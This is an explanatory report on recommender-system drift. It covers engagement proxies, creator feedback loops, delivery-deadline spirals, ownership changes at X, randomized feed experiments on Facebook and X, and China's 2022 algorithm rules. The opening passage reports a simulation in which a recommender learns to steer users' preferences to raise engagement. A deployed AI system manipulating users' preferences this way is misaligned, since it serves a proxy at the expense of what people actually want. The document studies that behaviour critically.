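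The reference points are debatable. If a person discovers opera through a recommender and comes to love it, they have moved away from both reference points, and that would count against the system. Carroll and colleagues accept such false alarms for the sake of caution. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related rule that caps how far a system may shift preferences from a baseline, both in a single step and in total. It adds that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

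The simulation shows that the incentive is coherent and that a system can learn to act on it, but not how often deployed systems do so. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that would reward steering, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice. They also had direct access to their simulated users' preferences, which no company has. When they estimated the preferences from clicks instead, their method still ranked the systems in the right order but rated the unrestricted long-run system too favourably, giving it a combined score of 8.91 when the true score was 6.33.

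### Creators adapt

Creators also respond to the ranking. Suppose half the posts on a cycling forum are repair guides and half are arguments, and the feed gives each argument 1.5 times as many views as each guide. Arguments then receive 60% of the views. If creators shift their effort until each type's share of posts matches its share of views, 60% of new posts are arguments, and these attract 69% of the views. Two rounds later, arguments receive 84% of the views, although neither the readers' tastes nor the ranking weights have changed.

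Politicians described such an adjustment after Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quoted an internal Facebook report from 2019 about political parties in Poland. One party's social media team estimated that its posts had shifted from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the algorithm. The party had an interest in blaming Facebook for its tone, but the team was also giving an unflattering account of its own conduct.

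Drift is harder to reverse once creators have adapted to it. An engineer can restore an old set of weights in a minute, but the people who wrote repair guides may have left. A random or chronological feed would not bring the guides back either, because it draws on the same depleted supply. This also makes the random feed a weaker standard for judging which shifts are safe.

### Delivery times in China

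The same loop can occur wherever software learns from people who are trying to meet its targets. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, an investigation of the food-delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me. One rider recalled that the maximum time for a three-kilometre order had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders lost pay for late deliveries, so they sped, ran red lights and rode against the traffic. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the magazine that this gave the system records of shorter journeys. The algorithm then used those records to shorten the deadlines again.

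A hypothetical example shows how small margins can shorten deadlines. Suppose riders aim to arrive with 10% of the allowed time to spare, in case a lift is slow, and the system sets the next deadline 5% above the average time it has recorded. Each round multiplies the deadline by 0.9 × 1.05, or 0.945, so a 40-minute deadline falls to about 30 minutes after five rounds. It stops falling only if the system allows at least 11% above the recorded average or riders can go no faster. Nobody has to decide that 30 minutes is right, because the system bases each new deadline on times that riders shortened as a precaution against being late.

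Better routing and denser restaurant networks can also shorten deliveries, and the magazine's reporting is not enough to separate their effect from the loop's. The system's records had a more basic defect, because they included the minutes riders saved but not the red lights they ran to save them. Ele.me responded to the reporting within a day by announcing a button that would let customers give riders five or ten extra minutes, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. China has since issued rules on how delivery platforms set their deadlines.

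### Drift through many small decisions

Companies usually test each change to a recommender on a small group of users for a week or two. Suppose each of 100 changes raises use by 0.2% and lowers satisfaction by 0.1%, and the company's surveys can detect only changes of 0.5% or more. Every test then shows a gain in use and no detectable loss of satisfaction. Together, the changes raise use by 22% and lower satisfaction by almost 10%. No test measures the total effect, because each compares the new version only with the one just before it.

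Short tests also fail to capture feedback loops. If only 1% of users see a new ranking, creators have little reason to adapt to it, so the test measures the new ranking on content made for the old one. Luo and colleagues similarly criticize tests that record only users' immediate responses. A one-week trial of the sleep reminders would have recorded the rise in late-night use but not what happened over the following eight weeks.

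### A new owner's priorities

A change of control can alter a recommender system much faster than a feedback loop does. TikTok's US operation changed hands more recently, but the best-documented case is Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X. Within days of the purchase, Musk announced that paying subscribers would get priority in replies, mentions and search. The code that Twitter published in March 2023 multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by four for viewers who followed them and by two for others. Users could not buy a verification badge under the previous owners, so whether an author paid was a new factor in ranking.

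In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of his posts about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Biden. The report relies on unnamed insiders and internal documents. The code published the following month contained a label for Musk's posts. The company described the label as a measurement tool and soon deleted it. Neither the label nor its deletion shows whether the boost existed.

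Evidence from outside the company has a different weakness, because it can be hard to tell a change to the algorithm from a surge of public interest. *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% from about 13 July 2024, well beyond the change for comparable accounts. But on that day a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him, which would have drawn readers to Musk under any ranking, so the timing fits both explanations equally well.

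Other changes since the purchase look more like ordinary tuning. For example, the company has reduced the weight of replies relative to likes, which it could have done just to reduce arguments. A multiplier for subscribers is easier to interpret, because it boosts a post when its author pays the company, regardless of what the viewer is likely to think of the post.

An owner's intervention can also keep affecting the feed after the rule behind it is removed, because users' responses to boosted posts become training data. Suppose cooking and football each have 10 clicks in the urn, and an owner promotes cooking until it collects 20 more. The owner then removes the boost, and the published code looks neutral again. But cooking now has 30 of the 40 clicks, so its average share of the feed from then on is 75%.

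## What have experiments found about the effects on users?

Most experiments on feeds compare two versions of the same service. One group gets the operator's ranked feed, and another gets a chronological feed, which usually shows the newest posts first from the accounts each person follows. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so later differences probably come from the feeds. But the algorithm still influences the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts they first saw in the ranked feed.

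Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people or posts normally differ. On a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile, and a rise of 0.5 SD moves them to about the 69th. When researchers find that feeds affect attitudes, the effects are mostly close to 0.1 SD.

### What Twitter's algorithm selected

In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts the platform's algorithm had chosen for them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared these with the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants answered questions about every post, and the two sets were mixed in random order. The table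 gives the difference between the algorithm's posts and the newest posts, in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political posts the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations (SD). After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents by 0.17 SD and better about their own side by 0.08 SD.

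The bottom row shows that users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall and disliked only its political posts. This qualifies Lerman's summary of the audit, which says that optimising for engagement reduces users' satisfaction. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed. At least for politics, then, a feed that held people's attention contained posts they said they did not want, as one would expect if engagement is a poor proxy for what users want.

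The researchers had predicted that the algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, because companies test how well their feeds bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also reported more anger and more of every other emotion the study measured. Labels from GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results for the content of the posts, so the findings don't depend only on readers' judgments.

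Milli and colleagues then built a third feed by taking the same posts, about twenty per person, and keeping the ten each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection. But most of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also had fewer posts by political opponents. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed both calmer and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of those without hostility, they removed much of the hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. They had only twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get different results.

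The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The researchers recorded reactions only right after each post, so the audit shows what the algorithm selected and how people first responded, but not whether their feelings about political opponents lasted.

Ranking posts by engagement also produces a very different order from ranking them by the values that people choose when asked. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users of X set weights on values such as caring and achievement, and re-ranked their feeds to match. Across 188 feeds, the new order and X's own had an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 53% of pairs of posts, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. A ranking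 unrelated to users' values, such as one by post length, might agree with X's order just as little, so the low figure does not prove that the new feeds served users well.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In one of them, Guess and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of volunteers a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December. About 40,000 people took part, according to a news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

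According to the summary in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), people with a chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The chronological feed is therefore not clearly better for a regulator who wants both civility and accuracy.

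The researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters), disagreement over issues, knowledge of the election, or turnout. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from people's feeds also did not change polarisation, but it reduced their knowledge of the news.

A third experiment tested whether people become polarised because they mostly hear from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how much of users' feeds came from each side. The median American Facebook user got 50.4% of their feed from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Explicitly political content made up about 7% of the median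 user's feed, so most of what people saw from their own side was not about politics.

In a three-month experiment with 23,377 volunteers, the researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Most of the replacement posts came from sources that leaned neither way. The treatment group also engaged with a higher proportion of the like-minded posts it still saw. The experiment found no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

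Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis. Michael Wagner, a professor the project asked to evaluate its rigour, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

Axios' *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023) has a headline that overstates the findings. The experiments showed that three months of a different feed did not undo polarisation, but years of ranking could still have helped to cause it. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents, also objected, in a report carried by Stars and Stripes (2023), that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed.

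### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook also changed its ranking during the experiment. After the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. The dates and effects of many of these changes remain secret. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes, although their control group used the ranked feed throughout. Jackson (2024) recounts in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that five researchers raised the problem in a letter to *Science* on 26 September 2024.

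*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect of the emergency measures using a dataset of links provided by Meta. The untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period beginning on election day, 3 November 2020. Guess and colleagues had reported that this share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut the share by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been only about 22%.

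That calculation is rough. The measures cannot have applied throughout the experiment, because nearly six weeks of it had passed by election day, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. But false claims about the election may have surged at the same time and hidden part of the measures' effect. The criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation much better than a chronological feed does, but it does not show that the ordinary algorithm spreads more misinformation.

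The experiment with like-minded sources ran over the same three months, but both of its groups kept a ranked feed, so the emergency measures affected them alike. The comparison between the groups is therefore fair, although it was made while Facebook was unusually cautious. Facebook later withdrew the measures, and some employees say it did so to protect growth.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

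In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

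| Outcome | Chronological to ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | no effect | no effect |

People who started using the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. People who switched the algorithm off did not shift in the opposite direction. That half of the experiment had 3,759 people, which made the estimate precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size.

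The algorithm had changed whom people followed. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that, by the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was nine percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so many of the algorithm's effects may have persisted in their chronological feeds. This would help explain why the Meta experiment found so little effect.

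The effect on opinions came from fairly small changes in content. Posts that the researchers classified as conservative made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. The share of posts from news organisations changed more, from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one, while posts from political activists and entertainers made up a larger share of the ranked feed.

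The shift in attitudes needs confirmation because the evidence for it comes from only about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment. They were slightly older and better educated than the other participants and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who choose their own settings may also respond differently to a feed in ways that a survey does not capture. Republicans and independents appeared to account for most of the shift, but the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. For most participants, the researchers had to rely on self-reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed.

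The experiment does not establish that Musk caused the conservative tilt. It took place about a year before he endorsed Trump, and Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Twitter's ranking, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content. The experiment measured the algorithm's effect in one summer, and researchers would have needed the same measurement from before the sale to show that the new owner had changed that effect.

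### Why the findings differ

The Facebook and X results conflict less than they seem to. Neither experiment found an effect on affective polarisation. The X experiment did find a shift in opinions on policy priorities and current events, which are probably less settled. The best estimate of that shift was 0.12 SD, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.21. In the Facebook experiment, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more on their own measures, so Facebook could have changed people's attitudes by slightly less than that without the experiment detecting it.

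Some attitudes would barely move in any short experiment. In a Tech Policy Press commentary, contributors who had worked on such studies argued that people hold fairly stable views on issues they consider important, and that temporarily changing one source of information rarely shifts those views. Participants in these experiments could still get information from their families, television and other websites.

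Experiments of this kind also change only the participants' feeds, not the rest of the network. A volunteer with a chronological feed on Facebook still saw posts that friends had found through the ranked feed, written by people who had learned what the ranking promotes. If ranking makes politicians' posts angrier, as the Polish party's social media team claimed, people in both groups read those posts, so comparing the groups doesn't measure the effect.

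In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, participants listened to songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. Researchers ran several copies of this market under identical conditions, and the songs' popularity varied widely from one copy to another. A song's quality, measured separately, was a poor guide to its success. The researchers could not have discovered this by altering the list for individual visitors within a single copy. Social networks are harder to divide into separate copies because friends would end up in different copies.

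The effect on users also depends on what is changed in the feed. According to *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), large experiments on feed algorithms, such as showing people more from the other party, have reduced polarisation in some cases and increased it in others. Moving hostile posts up or down X's ranked feed changed polarisation. A chronological feed changes the amount of news, the tone and the mix of sources all at once, and these changes may partly cancel out.

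All these experiments compare two feeds over weeks or months, which limits what they can show about drift. They support the claim that engagement is a poor guide to the political posts people want, and the X experiment is good evidence that a ranking can change some opinions. It remains unproven that years of feedback loops have made users more polarised, because nobody has kept a large group of people outside the loop for that long.

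### Rabbit holes

A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that grows narrower or more harmful as the user interacts with it. YouTube was the original example, because critics suspected its recommendations led people from ordinary political videos to extremist ones. A literature review, *Systematic review*, found seven studies of the question, six of which implicated YouTube's recommender in pathways to extremist content.

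However, several later studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other websites. People who arrive that way were probably already looking for the content. One study covered by the review recorded people's viewing through a browser plug-in and found that 9.2% of participants watched a video from an extremist channel, but this figure does not show what led them there.

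The two groups of studies often answer different questions. One of the six found that a user could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks. This shows that the path existed, but not that many people followed it. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* found that recommendations became only slightly more extreme as users followed a trail of videos. Channels it classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations. Yet over 32% of users, and up to 40% of those on the far right, encountered at least one such recommendation.

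Even a small share of recommendations can reach many people. If 1% of suggestions lead to problematic channels, and each suggestion is an independent draw, about a third of users will see at least one within 40 suggestions. Whether that is a serious failure depends on how users respond. Presumably most ignore the suggestion and a few subscribe.

The evidence is therefore against the claim that YouTube's algorithm routinely turns moderate viewers into extremists. It is weaker against the possibility that recommendations draw a small number of people who are already inclined toward extremism further into it. A subscription to a channel also doesn't prove that the algorithm played no part. On X, people followed activists because the ranked feed had shown those activists to them, and a study that began after the seven-week experiment would have recorded the follows as the users' own choice.

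TikTok's feed, by contrast, adapts even if the viewer hasn't subscribed to anything. Baumann and colleagues showed this for gaming and food, using automated accounts. Those subjects are harmless, but a system that cannot distinguish enjoyment from distress might respond similarly to a teenager who keeps watching videos about dieting. Lerman cites evidence from short-video platforms that recommenders show people at risk of eating disorders more videos about extreme dieting and body image.

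Tests with automated accounts and studies of real viewers can both be right, even when their results differ. An account that watches every dieting video to the end shows what the system will recommend to someone who behaves that way, but not how many people do or whether they would have found the same videos by searching. If vulnerable users are rare, a platform can be safe for nearly everyone and still supply harmful material very efficiently to a few.

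### Well-being

The evidence on well-being is mostly correlational. Lerman notes that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, consistently find that people who use digital platforms more have poorer mental health. This could be because unhappy people spend more time on their phones, or because a third factor such as loneliness causes both heavier use and poorer mental health.

There is much less randomised evidence about ranking. In the X experiment, switching feeds for seven weeks had no significant effect on life satisfaction, whichever feed people switched to. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm's posts made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, and also a little happier, but only at the moment of reading. Neither experiment tested whether several years of exposure cause harm.

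Some researchers pay people to deactivate their accounts for several weeks. These experiments test the effect of the whole platform, because participants lose access to friends, news and groups there as well as to the ranking. Even a clear improvement in their mood would not show that the recommender was the cause.

The randomised experiments also studied an older age group than the one that causes the greatest worry. Lerman's concern about mental health centres on adolescents, especially girls, who compare themselves with idealised bodies and lives. The Twitter and Facebook experiments admitted only adults, and the average participant in the X experiment was about 50.

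Averages can also hide serious harm to a minority. If a feed worsens the well-being of 2% of its users by 0.5 SD and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is 0.01 SD, and a study would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study of only the vulnerable users would need about 63 in each group. No ethics committee would let researchers show distressing videos to these users, but researchers could remove the videos from the feeds of a random half, much as Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than adding to it. They would need the platform's help, because only the operator can identify these users from their viewing and change what its app shows them.

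## How do China's rules define the values an algorithm must serve?

Since 1 March 2022, Chinese law has required recommender systems to uphold "mainstream value orientations". The phrase appears in the 35-article *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (the Provisions), which Stanford's DigiChina project translated in 2022. The idea that a feed should serve official values dates back to a 2017 dispute over a news app.

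### The attack on Toutiao

Toutiao, a news app from TikTok's creator ByteDance, chooses articles based on what each reader has read before. As of 2016, it had a claimed 175 million monthly users, who spent an average of 76 minutes a day on it (TechNode, 2017).

On 6 July 2017 the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper, ran a commentary called "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms" (translated by the China Media Project, a research group). The writer granted that algorithms save readers time and make journalists think about their audience, but objected that people click on horrific stories out of instinctive curiosity, and that instinct is not intelligence. Laskai's *Arguing with Robots* describes a second commentary, published on 18 September, that criticized Toutiao by name. It complained that the app's robot judged items only by whether they would attract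 users, and recommended a good editor instead.

Much of this resembles the arguments against engagement made by Lerman and by Kleinberg and colleagues, but they differ from the Party on what should replace the click. Kleinberg and colleagues would use what the user wants on reflection. The *People's Daily* wrote of truth and objectivity, but the China Media Project points out that the Party's approach to news rests on "guidance of public opinion", which means keeping society stable by controlling the media. A Chinese friend told Laskai that Toutiao's biggest appeal was that it filtered out state media. That sounds like a considered choice, so Toutiao may have served this reader well by Kleinberg and colleagues' standard while failing by the Party's.

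Official pressure increased in the spring of 2018. State television criticised Toutiao's advertisements on 29 March, and on 4 April the media regulator announced "rectification measures" against Toutiao and the video service Kuaishou. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) cited Chinese media reports that the authorities had ordered Toutiao and three other apps removed from app stores for up to three weeks. On 10 April the regulator closed Neihan Duanzi, a ByteDance joke-sharing app with 17 million users. According to Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018), many of them came for pornographic or vulgar videos, so the complaints were not only about politics.

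At about four the next morning, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, posted an apology, which the China Media Project also translated. He wrote that the company had overemphasized technology and had failed to see that socialist core values must guide it. He promised to educate all staff in those values, to distribute more content from "authoritative media", a code phrase for outlets the Party controls, and to expand the content review team from 6,000 people to 10,000. He wrote under extreme political pressure, so the letter is weaker evidence of his own beliefs than of what officials expected from a recommender, which included promoting approved sources as well as removing vulgar posts. Three weeks later, a state newspaper quoted a journalism professor who blamed "the wrong values behind the algorithms" (Zhang and Liu (2018), in *Government moves to clean up internet content*).

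### The 2021 plan

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, concludes that the original motive for regulating recommenders was to control content, because Toutiao threatened the Party's ability to choose which stories reached readers. Other concerns were added later. The magazine investigation of delivery riders in 2020 caused a public outcry, and within a year the planned rules included protections for workers. Sheehan also argues that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and technology companies all influenced the rules, contrary to the common belief that Party leaders dictated them.

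The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, released a draft of the Provisions on 27 August 2021. On 17 September the CAC and eight other bodies, including the Party's Central Propaganda Department, issued a broader policy document, published in English by DigiChina as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). It gave officials about three years to build a governance system for algorithms, with monitoring, security assessments and a register.

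Under the guiding opinion, officials are to look for "ideological" risks in algorithms as well as unfairness, and companies bear primary responsibility for the outcomes their algorithms produce. Companies should also use algorithms to spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content, more accurately and effectively. They are also asked to disclose what their algorithms optimise for, which would be useful to anyone trying to detect a bad proxy. Shen and Qu, in *China draws up plan to bring algorithms under state control*, reported the plan as a sign of tighter censorship.

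### What a feed must promote

The CAC and three other agencies published the final Provisions on 4 January 2022. Article 2 covers algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results, or dispatch work. The Provisions therefore apply to search engines and delivery platforms as well as social media feeds.

The central duty, in Article 6, requires providers to uphold mainstream value orientations, spread positive energy and direct their algorithms towards good. Providers must not use algorithms to harm national security or upset social order, and they must curb "harmful" information as well as illegal information. Article 11 lists the places where they should actively present content that fits the mainstream, including front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. It also requires a way for people to intervene manually. Under Article 13, a service that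 carries news needs a permit and may distribute news only from state-approved outlets.

Article 14, by contrast, restricts intervention. A provider may not use algorithms to block information, recommend something excessively or control trending searches to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Under the two articles, the legality of promoting a message depends on whom it benefits. An editor carries out Article 11 by moving an official story to the top of a trending list, but may break Article 14 by doing the same for a paying client. An owner who boosted his own posts, as Elon Musk reportedly did at Twitter, would probably break Article 14 too.

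The Provisions do not explain how to turn a mainstream orientation into a ranking formula. An engineer would need another measurable proxy, such as whether a post comes from an official outlet, and could then multiply the scores of those posts or reserve places for them. This would promote a lurid story from a state newspaper over a careful one by an independent writer, and official outlets could learn to exploit it.

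### Addiction, user tags and repetition

Article 8 requires providers to review their algorithms regularly, including the models, data and outcomes. Checking outcomes could reveal drift that a review of the code would miss. But the article does not set an interval, name a measure or require providers to publish the results. In an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, available in English from CSIS as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, IT professional Xiong Jie argues that it is also hard to establish whether a company has really reviewed a recommender's effects, because they appear only as statistical patterns over a long period. By contrast, inspectors who find an illegal post know at once that content review has failed.

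The same article bans models that violate laws or ethics, such as those that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. It does not define addiction. Time spent on an app would be a poor test because a long session may reflect either impulse or lasting interest.

Article 10 covers user tags, the labels a system attaches to a person's profile, such as "football fan". Providers may not record unlawful or harmful keywords as a user's interests and recommend content based on them. Even if a user's clicks reveal such an interest, the provider must not store it, which interrupts a feedback loop at the point where the system learns. A Chinese legal commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a social app that tags users with keywords about flaunting wealth and then sends them more such content.

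The draft had also banned "discriminatory or biased" tags, but the final version dropped the ban. The commentary defends the change, arguing that the words were too broad and too open to interpretation. The same objection applies to "mainstream value orientations", which the agencies kept.

Article 12 encourages providers to remove duplicate items, scatter similar ones through the feed, and make their ranking rules easier to understand. (The English translation renders 去重 as "de-weighting", but the term means removing duplicates.) The Provisions never mention the "information cocoon", the Chinese regulators' term for a feed narrowed to what a user already likes. Xiong traces the idea to *Infotopia*, a 2006 book by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The legal commentary nevertheless treats Article 12 as a technical safeguard against cocoons, and the ban on excessive recommendation and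 the right to switch off personalisation as further remedies.

### The off switch

Under Article 16, providers must tell users clearly that they use recommendation algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Article 17 requires them to offer either a feed that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. When a user turns it off, the provider must stop using it immediately. Users can also select or delete the tags used for their recommendations. If an algorithm has a major influence on someone's rights or interests, the provider must give them an explanation.

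Xiong had trouble finding the new switches on several large apps, even when looking for them. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, turning personalisation off almost emptied the main recommendation page. At most three new items appeared each day, old answers kept coming back and some items appeared twice, although Zhihu could have filled the page from its busy list of popular posts. Xiong suspected that Zhihu wanted to discourage people from using the switch. This was one person's rough count on one app, and it does not establish the company's motive. But the Provisions do not cover the quality of the feed that remains, so a company could comply and still make the choice unattractive.

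Xiong suggested that regulators consider requiring users' express permission before a company personalises anything. Such a rule would probably have more effect than a better button, since few users ever adjust a control.

Switching off personalisation can also serve the state's purpose. A feed that ignores individual tastes shows people much the same front page, where mainstream content should appear under Article 11. Laskai's friend had used personalisation to avoid state media, and would lose that filter by switching personalisation off.

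### Children, older people, workers and shoppers

Article 18 prohibits recommending anything to minors that might lead them to imitate dangerous behaviour or might otherwise harm their physical or mental health. It also bans using recommendations to get them addicted to the internet. The wording seems broad enough to cover a feed that sends dieting videos to a teenager at risk of an eating disorder, even if she keeps watching them. Providers should also develop versions of their services designed for minors. Article 19 requires providers to serve older people's needs, such as travel and medical care, and to take measures to detect fraud.

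Article 20 requires platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay and set working hours. The legal commentary expressed hope that this would end a period when riders got protection only after an article went viral. But Article 20 does not mention delivery deadlines, so a platform could pay riders properly and let them rest while its system kept cutting the time allowed for each order.

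Shoppers had complained about "big data swindling", in which a platform uses someone's habits to charge them more than others for the same thing. In a 2020 survey cited in the commentary, 73% of respondents opposed it. Article 21 forbids "unreasonable" differences in price or other terms based on a customer's preferences or buying habits, but does not define which differences are reasonable.

### What companies file and what the public sees

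Providers whose services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must file their algorithms with the CAC under Article 24. They report the type of algorithm, where they use it, the results of a self-assessment and the text they propose to publish. They must update the filing within ten working days of any change to that information. Article 27 also requires them to carry out a security assessment.

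The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that most consisted of a single page with six short answers. The entry for trending searches on Weibo, a social network, describes a score that adds a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". The entry omits the formula's numbers, so readers cannot compare the weights, as they can with X's published settings, or tell whether the company has changed them.

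The regulator receives more information. Sheehan and Du found from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies must name every training data set and its source, state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload the self-assessment. The manual does not show what the self-assessment must contain, and companies do not appear to hand over their code. Officials may also struggle to understand what they receive. According to a report cited by Sheehan and Du, ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC at one meeting.

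This kind of register can record a deliberate change, such as a new data set, but is less likely to reveal a gradual one. If a feed narrows because the system keeps learning from its own recommendations, the filed description may still be accurate, so the company has nothing to update. Regulators would have to examine the feed itself to detect the change. Article 28 allows this and requires companies to keep records and provide technical support and data.

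Pi, Li and Singh (2026) write in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that failure to register in China can also prevent a company from launching its service, whereas the British register of algorithms in central government involves no regulatory approval. The Provisions themselves are milder. Companies must file within ten working days of a service's launch, and under Article 25 the regulator can refuse a filing only if the materials are incomplete. Practice may be stricter than the text, or the paper's description may fit large generative models better, which it also covers and which face heavier requirements. Some local governments reward registration. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, ten times the largest fine in the Provisions.

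### Penalties

The Provisions set their own penalties for some breaches and refer others to existing laws and regulations.

| Subject of the breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Review of models and the addiction ban (Art. 8), user tags (10), manipulation of opinion (14), disclosure (16), off switch (17), filing (24) | Unless other laws already set a penalty, a warning and an order to correct; in grave cases or after a refusal, suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
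| Mainstream values (6 and 11), minors (18), older people (19), workers (20), consumers (21), security assessment (27) | Whatever other laws and regulations provide |
| Removing duplicates and scattering similar items (12) | None |

The maximum fine, about US$16,000 in early 2022, is trivial for a large platform. A ban on updates would cost a news app far more. The duty to uphold mainstream values still has force without a fine of its own, because regulators could already punish content they disliked. They closed Neihan Duanzi almost four years before the Provisions took effect. The Provisions added duties that apply before anything goes wrong and that cover how a system ranks posts as well as the posts themselves.

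### User protection or censorship?

Xiong considered the Provisions the first law to put specific constraints on algorithmic recommendation. Sheehan, writing for an American think tank, agreed that China was the first country to implement detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI. The legal commentary praised the Provisions for regulating the design of algorithms as well as their results, and for giving users rights over them. Whether users benefited depends on how the rules work in practice, and Xiong's experience with Zhihu was discouraging.

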